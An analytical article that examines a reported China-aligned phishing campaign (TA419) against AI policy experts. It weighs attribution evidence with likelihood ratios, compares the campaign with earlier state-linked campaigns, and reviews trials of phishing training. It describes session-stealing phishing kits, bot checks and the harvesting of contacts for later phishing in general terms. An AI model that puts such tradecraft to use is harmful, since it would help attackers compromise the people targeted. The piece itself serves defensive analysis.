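Intruders can work quickly. In Elastic's description of Tycoon 2FA, the person or program exploring the account typically appeared 10 to 20 minutes after the theft, then sent dozens of requests within a minute. These looked up the victim's role, the mailbox settings (including any forwarding rules) and as many as a thousand contacts at a time. Elastic says the intruders used the contacts to find the next people to phish. A policy analyst's contacts would be valuable for this, and a message from her real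 account would be much harder to recognise as false than one from somebody pretending to be Lynne Parker.

The session would give the hackers only the analyst's permissions, which normally don't include reading the director's mailbox or changing settings for the whole organisation. An administrator's session would be far more dangerous.

Proofpoint's analysis shows that TA419 built a page that could steal such sessions, and the effort it put into the script suggests that it meant to use them. But an analyst who gets past the bot check can examine the part of the page that runs in the visitor's browser without seeing any victim's data. Any stolen logins would be on the hackers' server.

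In the BigBear investigation, the security company CloudSEK got into the criminals' control panel and found 5,137 stolen records from 3,331 network addresses. Only 474 of the records were complete sessions that had passed MFA, although the kit was able to steal full sessions. Proofpoint has not reported similar access to TA419's server, so there is no comparable count of what the group took.

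## The evidence that the hackers were Chinese

Proofpoint judged that a single group, TA419, has run a series of campaigns against people in the US and Japan since April 2025, and that this group serves China's interests. The second judgement depends heavily on the first, because the targets that point most clearly to China were in campaigns other than the AI one.

### Whether one group ran all the campaigns

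Help Net Security quotes Mark Kelly of Proofpoint on TA419's recurring habits. The group usually registers its domains through NameSilo, an American company that sells web addresses. It puts them behind Cloudflare, whose network sits between a website and its visitors, hiding the real server's address. Its phishing domains typically have names that suggest file sharing or cloud services.

Many unrelated phishing groups do the same, so these habits link two campaigns only weakly. The script that TA419 added to its phishing kit is better evidence, because it appears to be the group's own, while anyone can download Frameless BitB, the tool that draws the fake login window. Finding the script on two phishing sites would suggest that the same people built both. The outlets don't say whether Proofpoint found it in the 2025 campaigns or only in the recent ones.

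Even a private tool can mislead analysts if a supplier sells it to several teams. Dakota Cary, a China analyst at the security company SentinelOne, said that companies selling hacking services to the Chinese state have multiplied and now offer niche services. In CBS 58's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* (2026), he said this makes it "harder for defenders to cluster activity".

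Companies also divide hackers into groups differently. Many researchers use the name Mustang Panda for what Proofpoint tracks as two groups, TA416 and UNK_SteadySplit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Target European Governments in Espionage Campaigns*.

Proofpoint may have combined the work of separate teams under the name TA419. If different people imitated Japanese organisations and wrote to American AI experts, the Japanese targets are not evidence of who sent the AI emails. The press accounts name only four of the group's domains and don't give registration dates, which is too little information for an outsider to test the grouping.

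### The reported reasons for suspecting China

According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, Proofpoint based its attribution on the types of malware the group used, its internet infrastructure, and targets that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. RBC-Ukraine mentions only the match with Beijing's interests and presents it as showing that the Chinese government supports the group. That is a weak argument on its own, since a hacker can be interested in the same subjects as a government without working for it.

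At least one secondary account also cites corroboration from industry partners, presumably other security or technology companies. Reuters, Help Net Security, ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine do not mention it.

Security companies often state how confident they are in an attribution. In January 2026, Cisco's research team Talos linked a group it calls UAT-8837 to China with "medium confidence", because its methods overlapped with those of other hackers from the region. The Hacker News' *China-Linked APT Exploits Sitecore Zero-Day in Attacks on American Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the same group was behind a similar set of attacks described by Google's Mandiant. The coverage of TA419 gives no confidence level. Kelly wrote that the activity "likely" supports Chinese intelligence objectives, but this is a judgment about its purpose, and he may be more or less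 sure of who was behind it.

One way to weigh each reason is to compare how probable the evidence would be if a China-aligned group had sent the emails with how probable it would be if somebody else had. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's mind. A ratio of 5 means the evidence is five times as probable if a China-aligned group sent the emails.

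### The phishing kit and the unexplained malware

Frameless BitB is free, and criminals use the same trick, so its ratio is about 1. The OneDrive disguise is no more informative. Microsoft found that customers of Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service popular with criminals, could imitate OneDrive login pages, and Proofpoint tracks a group that imitates them for money. ITPro's *Warning issued as surge in OAuth device code phishing* identifies that group as TA2723.

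If Reuters' unexplained phrase refers to malware from other TA419 campaigns, that malware might be the best evidence in the case, but if the phrase means only the phishing kit, it adds almost nothing. None of the outlets names a malicious program that TA419 used.

Proofpoint's work on TA415, another group it considers China-aligned, shows how malware can support an attribution. In 2025 that group sent files that ran WhirlCoil, a small Python program that opened a connection through Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's software for programmers, and let the hackers run commands on the victim's computer. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese TA415 Uses VS Code Remote Tunnels* (2025), the sequence had hardly changed since attacks on aerospace, chemical and other companies in September 2024. An unrelated group would have been unlikely to reproduce so many of the same steps, so investigators could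 more easily connect the 2025 emails with a group they already knew.

Malware can also contain traces of the computer it was written on. The security company Volexity linked the development of a program called GOVERSHELL to systems that used Simplified Chinese, the standard written form in mainland China. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that this strengthened Volexity's view that UTA0388, the group behind the program, served China. Such traces aren't conclusive, since a careful impostor could plant them, but they would be much more common in the work of Chinese hackers than in that of Iranian or Russian ones.

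Nobody has reported a trace of this kind for TA419. The "technical artifacts" that Kelly reportedly mentioned to CNN could include one, such as a comment in Chinese in the group's script. They could also be details that only link one TA419 campaign to another, which would support attributing the campaigns to one group but wouldn't be evidence that the group is Chinese.

### The hosting and the domain registrar

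Cloudflare and NameSilo are American companies with customers around the world. Chinese espionage groups do use or imitate Cloudflare's services. Between September 2025 and January 2026, for instance, TA416 put fake copies of Cloudflare's bot check in front of its malicious files.

Criminals have the same preference. In September 2025, Cloudflare and Microsoft acted against RaccoonO365, a service that rented out kits for stealing Microsoft 365 logins. Its kits also used a bot check, and Cloudflare's announcement indicates that the operation had exploited the company's free tier.

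The choice of hosting companies fits a Chinese group, but it fits most other phishing groups nearly as well, so a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 seems fair for this evidence.

The server behind Cloudflare could be more informative, because analysts might find that the group rented it from the same small supplier as a known Chinese operation, or that the two operations shared it. Reuters says infrastructure contributed to the attribution, so Proofpoint may know more about the servers than appears in the published quotations.

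### Why the targets are the best public evidence

Targeting AI policy experts would, by itself, be only weak evidence that the hackers were Chinese. American export controls affect chip makers, cloud companies and governments in many countries, so Russia, the Gulf states, several American allies and private investors would also want early notice of new rules.

The group's other targets narrow the field. Since 2025 it has pursued people in defence, energy and foreign policy, mostly with a connection to the US or Japan. It has also registered domains that imitate particular organisations and one politician:

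- Two domains misspell "heritage" in order to imitate the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.
- One, containing "tw-koryu", imitates the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association. Japan has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and the association does much of the work of an embassy there.
- One, "shinjirou", resembles the official website of Shinjirō Koizumi, Japan's defence minister.

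Of these, the Japan-Taiwan association probably points most strongly to China, which claims Taiwan and closely watches the island's relations with Japan. Iran has little reason to care about those relations, and an ordinary criminal would choose a bank or a delivery company because more people would recognise the name. By contrast, the Heritage Foundation would interest almost any foreign intelligence service, and a Japanese defence minister would interest Russia and North Korea as well as China.

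The registration dates would help show whether the interest in Koizumi was about defence. He was agriculture minister before he became defence minister in October 2025. A domain registered before then would be weaker evidence of an interest in defence, because it might reflect interest in him as a prominent politician who could become prime minister.

Proofpoint mainly sees its own customers' email, so a large share of American and Japanese targets could partly reflect where those customers are. These domains help because the hackers' choice to imitate a Taiwan-related body didn't depend on who Proofpoint's customers were. But a domain name shows only whom the hackers imitated. They may have used the Heritage domains to write to people elsewhere, just as they used Lynne Parker's name to write to other experts.

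OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. This is separate evidence of Chinese interest in the American debate on AI, but it doesn't connect anyone to TA419, because trying to influence a debate is different from stealing its participants' email.

TA419's targets fit China better than any other single country, mainly because they combine Taiwan, Japanese defence and American technology policy. Comparing China with other suspects matters because its intelligence services have such wide interests that analysts could make almost any set of government, defence or technology targets fit them.

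### A worked example

The following calculation is purely illustrative. It shows how the pieces of evidence combine, and its numbers are not measurements.

Suppose a reader begins with even odds, 1 to 1, that the group is China-aligned. The reader then gives the phishing kit a likelihood ratio of 1, the hosting 1.2 and the targets 5. Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio gives

1 × 1 × 1.2 × 5 = 6.

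The odds that the hackers were Chinese are now 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 1), or about 86%. Nearly all the support for this comes from the choice of targets, without which the same reader would stop at 55%.

| Likelihood ratio for the targets | Final odds | Probability of a China-aligned group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
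| 10 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The right ratio for the targets depends on who the other suspects are. It might be far above 10 if they are ordinary criminals, who rarely pursue experts on export controls, but only 2 or 3 if they are another government's spies. The ratio should also be lower for someone who thinks Proofpoint may have merged two separate groups, because the Taiwan-related domain might then have nothing to do with the AI emails.

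The example treats all the targets as one piece of evidence because multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece adds something new. A group that already pursues Japanese defence experts is more likely to imitate the defence minister, whichever country it works for. Giving the think tanks, the minister and the Taiwan association a likelihood ratio of 5 each would count much the same fact three times and produce odds of 150 to 1.

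The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who began at one chance in four would reach 67% with the original ratios. CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026), and starting at 58% would raise the result to 89%. That figure may not apply here, because TA419 wrote to think tanks, universities and law firms. It also excludes attacks by criminals and depends on attributions that involve the same kind of judgement.

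### Hackers from Iran and North Korea also pose as experts

The impersonation of a well-known expert is weak evidence of the hackers' nationality, because Iranian and North Korean groups have used the method for years.

In 2021 Proofpoint described a campaign by TA453, a group it connects with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The hackers posed as scholars at SOAS, a university in London that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. They invited journalists, academics and experts on the Middle East to an online conference, and sent a registration link only after some correspondence. The link led to a password-stealing page that the hackers had placed on the hijacked website of a radio station connected to the university.

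A campaign in the summer of 2025 was a closer match. A group that Proofpoint calls UNK_SmudgedSerpent posed as Suzanne Maloney, who directed foreign policy research at the Brookings Institution, and approached more than 20 people at a US think tank. It, too, began with a harmless proposal to collaborate and later sent a link to a fake Microsoft login page. Proofpoint suspected Iran, partly because the emails dealt with Iranian politics. The group's methods overlapped with those of three Iranian groups, so Proofpoint gave it a separate, provisional name.

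North Korea's Kimsuky group often impersonates journalists, academics and think-tank staff. The US and South Korean governments issued a joint warning about this in June 2023. Kimsuky sometimes sends no malicious link and just asks experts what they think about policy towards North Korea, so it can get the information it wants from a reply without stealing a password.

Without the subjects of the emails and the names of the targets, a description of TA419 could easily pass for one of UNK_SmudgedSerpent, so impersonation should get a likelihood ratio of about 1. The ratio could be slightly lower if Iranian and North Korean groups use impersonation more than Chinese groups do. A ratio of 0.8 would lower the 86% in the worked example to 83%.

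North Korea is the more serious of the two alternatives. Its hacking group Kimsuky has long pursued targets in Japan as well as the United States, and a Japanese defence minister is an obvious subject for it. But its emails usually concern the Korean peninsula or nuclear weapons rather than relations between Japan and Taiwan, chip supply chains or Claude's military uses. Proofpoint also tracks North Korean groups closely, so its analysts were well placed to notice a resemblance. None of the outlets reports whether the analysts considered and rejected this explanation.

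### What corroboration could add

Nobody has described the reported support from industry partners, so readers cannot assign it a ratio. If a partner had watched the hackers manage their phishing server from a network in mainland China, a ratio of 10 for that observation would raise the odds in the worked example from 6:1 to 60:1, a probability of about 98%. If the partner had only received the same phishing emails, the odds would stay at 6:1. If it had looked at the same list of targets and reached the same conclusion, including its opinion would count the targets twice.

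A 2025 case shows how corroboration can add new evidence. Proofpoint had described a group of hackers it called UNK_DropPitch, Volexity had described one it called UTA0388, and the two groups' infrastructure overlapped. *Cyber Operation* (2025) then reported that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with both. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI could see the registration address in its own records, which neither security company had.

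Evidence about hackers' 2025 impersonation of Congressman John Moolenaar also came from several sources. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that the House committee he chairs confirmed the phishing attempt, and SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant examined the malware.

No government or other security company is publicly known to have confirmed or disputed Proofpoint's finding on TA419. News stories rely on Proofpoint for the Chinese connection, and Malpedia's entry only catalogues the report. The lack of a challenge is slightly reassuring, because rival companies have the expertise to notice an obvious error. But a rival without data on the group would have no basis for comment, and governments often take months or years to comment on such cases, or never do.

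On 8 October, a week after Proofpoint's report, the US, Britain and other allies issued a warning about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China's Integrity Technology Group* says that hackers connected with the company stole email from Microsoft 365 accounts. They reportedly got in by guessing passwords with an automated tool, whereas TA419 persuaded people to log in through a fake page. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* does not mention TA419.

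### China's response

The Chinese embassy did not immediately answer Reuters, and no later Chinese reply about TA419 is publicly known. Neither this silence nor Beijing's standing denial of cyberespionage helps settle the question, because governments rarely admit to spying and Beijing would probably respond the same way whether or not the group worked for it. A specific reply could be more useful, such as one that identified another owner of the phishing domains or an error in Proofpoint's analysis.

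### How the case compares with a criminal indictment

In September 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese men for hacking more than 100 companies and other organisations. Security researchers had attributed the attacks to APT41, another name for TA415. The department also charged two Malaysian businessmen with helping some of the hackers profit from break-ins at video game companies. Three of the Chinese defendants worked for Chengdu 404, which presented itself as an ordinary security business.

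The indictments contained claims about named people that were specific enough for a court to test. Prosecutors can get search warrants for email accounts and servers, which give them evidence a security company normally can't get. The prosecutors described one defendant's boast to a colleague that he was close to China's Ministry of State Security. Investigators also seized hundreds of accounts, servers and domains.

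An indictment is an accusation, issued by a grand jury that hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Chinese defendants remained out of reach, so no trial tested the evidence against them. The charges were more specific about who did the hacking than about whether the state had ordered any of it. Much of the activity was for profit, and officials emphasised that the hackers believed their connections would protect them.

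A more recent case lies somewhere between that indictment and Proofpoint's report. In 2026 US officials accused a 17-employee company in Nanjing of supporting hackers. CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* describes a sworn court statement that former soldiers on the staff used their military contacts to win hacking contracts. CNN checked part of the story itself, finding job advertisements in which the company sought engineers capable of "large-scale penetration projects".

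Nobody has published anything comparable about TA419. Citizen Lab suspected that another group, which seemed only to break into email accounts, was working under contract and that others used the access it gained. TA419's known work is also mostly stealing logins, so it could be a contractor with a similar arrangement.

American investigators may be able to learn more than Proofpoint can, because a US court can order Cloudflare and NameSilo, both American companies, to hand over their records, though nobody has reported such an order. Cloudflare should know the address of the server behind each phishing site, and NameSilo should have payment and contact details for the domains. Some of those details are probably false, and the hackers may have rented the servers through an intermediary.

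## What the hackers wanted, judged from earlier cases and the policy disputes of 2026

Proofpoint inferred what the hackers wanted mainly from whom they approached. It said the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone", according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times.

Proofpoint's use of "alone" left open the possibility that the hackers also wanted technology. Stan dropped the word and reported an interest in how the US develops policy "rather than a desire to steal technology", as if Proofpoint had ruled out theft. RBC-Ukraine made a different mistake by describing a hunt for US military secrets in its headline. Its article mentions only analysis of military uses of AI and information about export controls, and a think-tank analyst shouldn't have classified material in an ordinary mailbox.

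### Three possible aims

The hackers may have wanted to learn about policy plans. If so, they would choose people who help write rules or hear about them early, whether or not those people understood the technology. They would try to read their targets' email undetected for as long as possible. They might also learn something from a reply alone.

The hackers may instead have wanted to use a trusted email account to reach other people. If so, the best targets would be experts with many contacts in government or industry, and some of those contacts would eventually receive malicious messages from an expert's real account. The law firm Paul Hastings describes similar behavior by North Korea's Kimsuky group, which has stolen logins from think tanks and academics and later used them for wider espionage.

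A third possibility is that they wanted AI companies' technology, such as code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy of it). Hackers who want this would normally approach engineers, researchers or IT administrators. A policy expert would be useful mainly as a way to reach someone inside a company.

The hackers could use one stolen mailbox for all three aims. They could read an expert's mail for months, then write from that account to an official or an engineer. The targets and subjects of the emails can therefore make one aim seem more likely, but they can't rule out the others.

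### Two earlier campaigns

The table compares TA419's AI emails with two earlier campaigns by groups that Proofpoint tracks separately.

| | UNK_SweetSpecter, May 2024 | TA415, July and August 2025 | TA419, February and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fewer than 10 people connected with one US AI organisation | Specialists in trade, economic policy and US-China relations | Experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy |
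| Disguise | A ChatGPT user | A congressman and a business association | A former White House official, an economist and an Anthropic employee |
| Request | Help with error messages | Comments on a draft law, or attendance at a private briefing | Advice on AI policy |
| Method | Malware in an attached file | A link to a file that opened the computer to remote control | A link to a fake login page, sent after a reply |
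| Likely aim, according to Proofpoint | Unpublished information about generative AI | The direction of US-China economic relations | The direction of US AI policy |

### The attempt on OpenAI

Proofpoint did not name the AI organisation whose people UNK_SweetSpecter approached in May 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI announced that a group called SweetSpecter had tried to phish its employees. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reported the announcement on 9 October, so a reader could easily take the phishing for a second attack, five months after the first.

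The Proofpoint and OpenAI reports on SugarGh0st almost certainly describe the same campaign. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) says a tip alerted the company in May 2024, and it credits Proofpoint for the image of the email. Both companies describe an attached zip file that installed SugarGh0st, a program for controlling someone else's computer. *SweetSpecter* is part of a longer OpenAI report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), which links to Proofpoint's original article. ITPro says that OpenAI employees were among the group's targets.

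OpenAI said the hackers emailed both work and personal addresses, and that its security systems kept the emails out of the work accounts. It said the attempts on both were unsuccessful.

Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI. The email mentioned a particular AI tool, and the sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". This fits an attempt to steal technology, and it differs from TA419's approach in almost every respect. But Proofpoint did not claim high confidence that the campaign served a specific state objective.

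The group's earlier targets would have given little reason to expect this attack. Proofpoint had previously seen it target a telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. OpenAI linked it to activity that Unit 42 had described as long-term espionage against at least seven government entities. The hackers in that campaign looked for material on embassies, military operations and political meetings. Since a group interested in diplomacy also targeted an AI company, TA419's record of pursuing foreign policy experts doesn't rule out an interest in technology.

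OpenAI said that UNK_SweetSpecter was still phishing governments around the world at the same time. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts on the group's infrastructure whose users had asked, among other things, what subjects would interest government employees.

### TA415 and the false congressman

In the summer of 2025, TA415 used a pretext much closer to TA419's. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes emails sent in the name of John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The emails asked recipients to comment on a draft law that would impose broad sanctions on China. Other emails, supposedly from the US-China Business Council, invited people to a closed-door briefing on US relations with Taiwan and China.

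TA415 used a sanctions bill and TA419 used a Senate report to appeal to experts' wish to influence Congress. Both groups chose subjects on which China would want advance information. A sanctions law could cut Chinese companies off from American business, and export controls limit which chips they can buy.

The emails went out while the US and China were negotiating over trade. Proofpoint judged that TA415's main aim was probably to learn where economic relations between the two countries were heading. It attributed the campaign to TA415 with high confidence but was more cautious about motive, writing that the precise reasons for such changes in targeting are "frequently opaque".

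TA415 had been attacking businesses less than a year earlier, and Proofpoint thought its shift to targeting policy experts suggested new instructions or priorities. The group is a private contractor, so the shift could also mean it had taken on another customer.

TA415's file sent the hackers a list of the contents of several folders on the victim's computer, then gave them remote control of the computer, which is useful for nearly any kind of espionage. TA419 tried to steal the victim's Microsoft account, which would be most useful for reading what the victim writes and receives.

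Other cases confirm that hackers linked to China seek political information as well as technology. In 2023, according to Paul Hastings, a group known as Storm-0558 got into senior American officials' email. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reported that someone had impersonated Chen, a journalist who has worked with it. With help from Citizen Lab, it linked the impersonation to a wider campaign against the network that followed its 2025 investigation into how Beijing threatens critics abroad. The hackers in that case had an obvious political motive and no apparent prospect of obtaining technology.

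### What CrowdStrike's 58% counts

CrowdStrike (2026) linked Chinese groups to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies, which seems to point to technology theft. The company titled its June press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build".

The figure covers computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductor and software companies in the year to 31 March 2026. TechInformed's full breakdown is 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia.

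CrowdStrike excluded one very active North Korean group, Famous Chollima, because its volume would have skewed the results. Members of this group use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike separately attributes to it 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's network by hand. If both percentages referred to the same kind of intrusion, including the group would reduce China's share to

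0.585 × (1 − 0.47) = 0.31, or 31%.

CrowdStrike may count the two categories differently, so this is only a rough indication of how much the exclusion matters.

The number of cases may also be small. A total of 41 intrusions, of which 24 were Chinese, 9 North Korean, 6 Iranian and 2 Russian, would produce exactly these percentages. Some larger totals would too, and neither CrowdStrike's press release nor its online summary gives the actual number.

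The statistic shows who broke into technology companies, but not what they wanted. CrowdStrike is more cautious in its online summary than in its press release, calling AI capabilities "likely a high-value target". It also describes a Chinese group, Sunrise Panda, that targeted technology companies' mail systems in East and Southeast Asia, possibly to reach government communications. Some of the intrusions in the 58% may therefore have been political espionage.

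AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says* notes that CrowdStrike named none of the victims, which makes its account of the attackers' motives hard to check. The Chinese embassy rejected CrowdStrike's report, saying that China opposes hacking.

Judging from CrowdStrike's report, some Chinese groups probably want American AI technology, but they seem to look for it at technology companies. The report therefore gives little reason to think that TA419 was looking for that technology in policy experts' mailboxes.

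### Military use of Claude

TA419's February email was about the US military's use of Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the case was still in the courts in the autumn.

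In February, a foreign intelligence service would have wanted to know whether the US military would keep using Claude, for which tasks and on what terms. An analyst following the dispute might have had notes from conversations with officials or Anthropic staff, or a draft paper with comments from both. Such material could reveal how far each side would compromise.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes a researcher who used Claude to develop software for suppressing air defences. One of the software's default scenarios included 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found signs that the researcher had links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The case makes Chinese interest in the American military's use of Claude more plausible, but nothing connects the researcher with TA419.

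### Distillation

In April the argument turned to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without seeing its code or weights. On 23 April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. PBS News (2026) reported that the administration promised to work with American companies to identify the campaigns.

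Congress was considering penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee had advanced a bill the day before the memo. The bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI had already accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek in February. Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude.

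An expert who advised on the bill might know which companies Congress or the administration wanted to put on the list, which a Chinese developer could use to prepare for sanctions. Correspondence with AI companies might also reveal how they detect distillation, which the developer could use to avoid detection, so an interest in policy can have a technological purpose.

Distillation also makes it less likely that TA419 was trying to get at the models through policy experts. A developer that wants to imitate Claude can open accounts, ask it questions and train on the answers, whereas a think-tank analyst's mailbox would contain no comparable training data. Anthropic (2026) was still disrupting distillation operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and Tom's Hardware puts the alleged number of training queries for Alibaba alone at 151 million.

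### Export controls

In one of its July emails, TA419 asked for help with a report on AI export controls. These controls limit access to the most advanced chips, so they have become more important to China as its developers try to catch up. Lawfare noted that Huawei's AI chips perform less well than Nvidia's best and that Chinese companies cannot make as many. It argued that the US needs both export controls and measures against distillation.

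IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* makes a similar recommendation. IAPS is a think tank, and its memo, a follow-up to one from March, urges the White House to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anyone can read the published version. A mailbox might also contain earlier drafts, officials' comments on them and an explanation of why some proposals had been dropped. (IAPS is an example of the kind of organisation that does this work, and there is no indication that TA419 approached it.)

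Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also planned a summit for 14 May, and AsiaOne quotes the Chinese embassy as saying the two leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Chinese negotiators would benefit from knowing which controls the Americans considered essential and which they might relax. American officials set those positions but may consult experts outside government.

Companies would also value this information, since a Chinese buyer that learnt the US was about to restrict a particular chip could stock up before the rule took effect. American lawyers who advise on export rules might also hold their clients' licence applications, some of which may contain technical details. That could help explain why TA419 targets law firms, though none of the outlets gives this as a reason.

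### Access to models before release

The US government also began to intervene in the release of the most capable models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for unreleased models. The framework would give the government access to the models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's later article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

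Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the administration had revoked public access to it. Both could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreign users. The models became available again on 1 July.

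OpenAI faced restrictions too. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Those companies would have had a commercial reason to find out how long the limits would last and which countries they would affect.

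Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the system as arbitrary. If officials were deciding case by case, published rules would have been a poor guide to their next decisions, and private accounts of their thinking would have been more valuable.

When TA419 began its July campaigns, the administration was still working on the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the text in early August and declined to publish it. Experts whom officials had consulted might therefore have known in July about plans that were never made public. It is unknown whether any of TA419's targets had seen a draft, and the classified test should not have been in their email.

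### Why the timing doesn't prove a motive

TA419 sent its first July email a week after Anthropic's models returned. The timing is weak evidence that the hackers were reacting to the dispute over model releases, because there were so many disputes in 2026 that almost any date would have looked significant.

The 77 days from 23 April to 8 July, inclusive, covered six events: the memo of 23 April, the summit planned for 14 May, the executive order of 2 June, the withdrawal of 12 June, OpenAI's announcement of 26 June and the return of Anthropic's models on 1 July. Of those days, 67 fall on the date of one of these events or within two weeks after it, so a date picked at random from the period would have had an 87% chance of looking like a prompt response to at least one of them.

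The February email is also a problem for any explanation based on the events of the spring and summer, because TA419 was already interested in AI policy before the memo, the order and the withdrawal. The group has been phishing since at least April 2025, so the disputes of 2026 can at most explain why it turned to AI.

The hackers had probably prepared their attempt on OpenAI before Reuters reported on 8 May 2024 that America planned to restrict Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint pointed out that the campaign coincided with the Reuters report, but the firm's own list of technical evidence dates the first sighting of several of the malicious files to the same day. The hackers could still have known of the plans from other sources.

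The news also affects which pretext hackers choose. An expert on export controls is more likely to answer an email about them when they are in the news. Hackers who wanted only the expert's contacts would have the same reason to mention a current dispute, so the subject of an email is weaker evidence of motive than who received it.

### Which aim fits best

The evidence suggests that the hackers were interested in policy plans. TA419 chose people who work on AI policy and tried to get into their work accounts. Proofpoint's explanation also fits the group's older interests in defence and foreign policy. A year earlier, TA415 had used a similar pretext, apparently with a similar aim. Lynne Parker said that such an aim would not be surprising.

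The hackers may also have wanted to use the mailboxes to reach other people. The group's phishing page kept victims signed in, which would help with either reading or sending mail. But the known emails came from impostors, and nobody has reported one from an expert's real account. If TA419 had been collecting mailboxes for this purpose since April 2025, one might expect at least one such message to have come to light. The group may have stolen too few accounts, or Proofpoint may have missed the messages.

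There is little evidence that the hackers sent the AI emails to reach the companies' technology. In 2024 UNK_SweetSpecter posed as an outsider to reach people at an AI company, but in February TA419 posed as an Anthropic employee to reach an outsider. That would be an odd way to look for Anthropic's code, though an analyst's contacts might have led the hackers to someone inside the company.

The apparent lack of engineers among the targets is weaker evidence than it seems, because Proofpoint might not have seen emails to AI companies that use another email security supplier. TA419 has also targeted defence contractors, which have a lot of valuable technology, so the word "alone" in Proofpoint's statement is a sensible precaution when applied to the group's work as a whole.

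If TA419 is a contractor, as Citizen Lab suspected of the other group it studied, the people who wrote the emails may simply have received a list of names. In that case, whoever drew up the list would be the one interested in AI policy, and the writers might not be.

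## What trials and field data say about defences

Proofpoint advised organisations to adopt passkeys or another login method that resists phishing. It advised people TA419 might target to treat unexpected messages about their field as a possible first step in an attack, and to check them through "another independent medium", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The reported advice doesn't mention staff training, although Proofpoint sells it. The results of large trials of training suggest that leaving it out was sensible.

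### Staff training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page from Proofpoint's library or based on it. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

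On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. For an email about a document on OneDrive, the service TA419 imitated, the click rate was 9.9% in the control group and between 8.5% and 9.4% in each trained group.

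The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who did not, though more careful people may be more likely to finish. The centre's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

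Other studies differ on whether training helps a little or does harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Daniele Lain and colleagues, followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months. Ho and colleagues note that trained staff in that study clicked more often than untrained staff. In a later trial by Lain's team, training worked no better than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing again.

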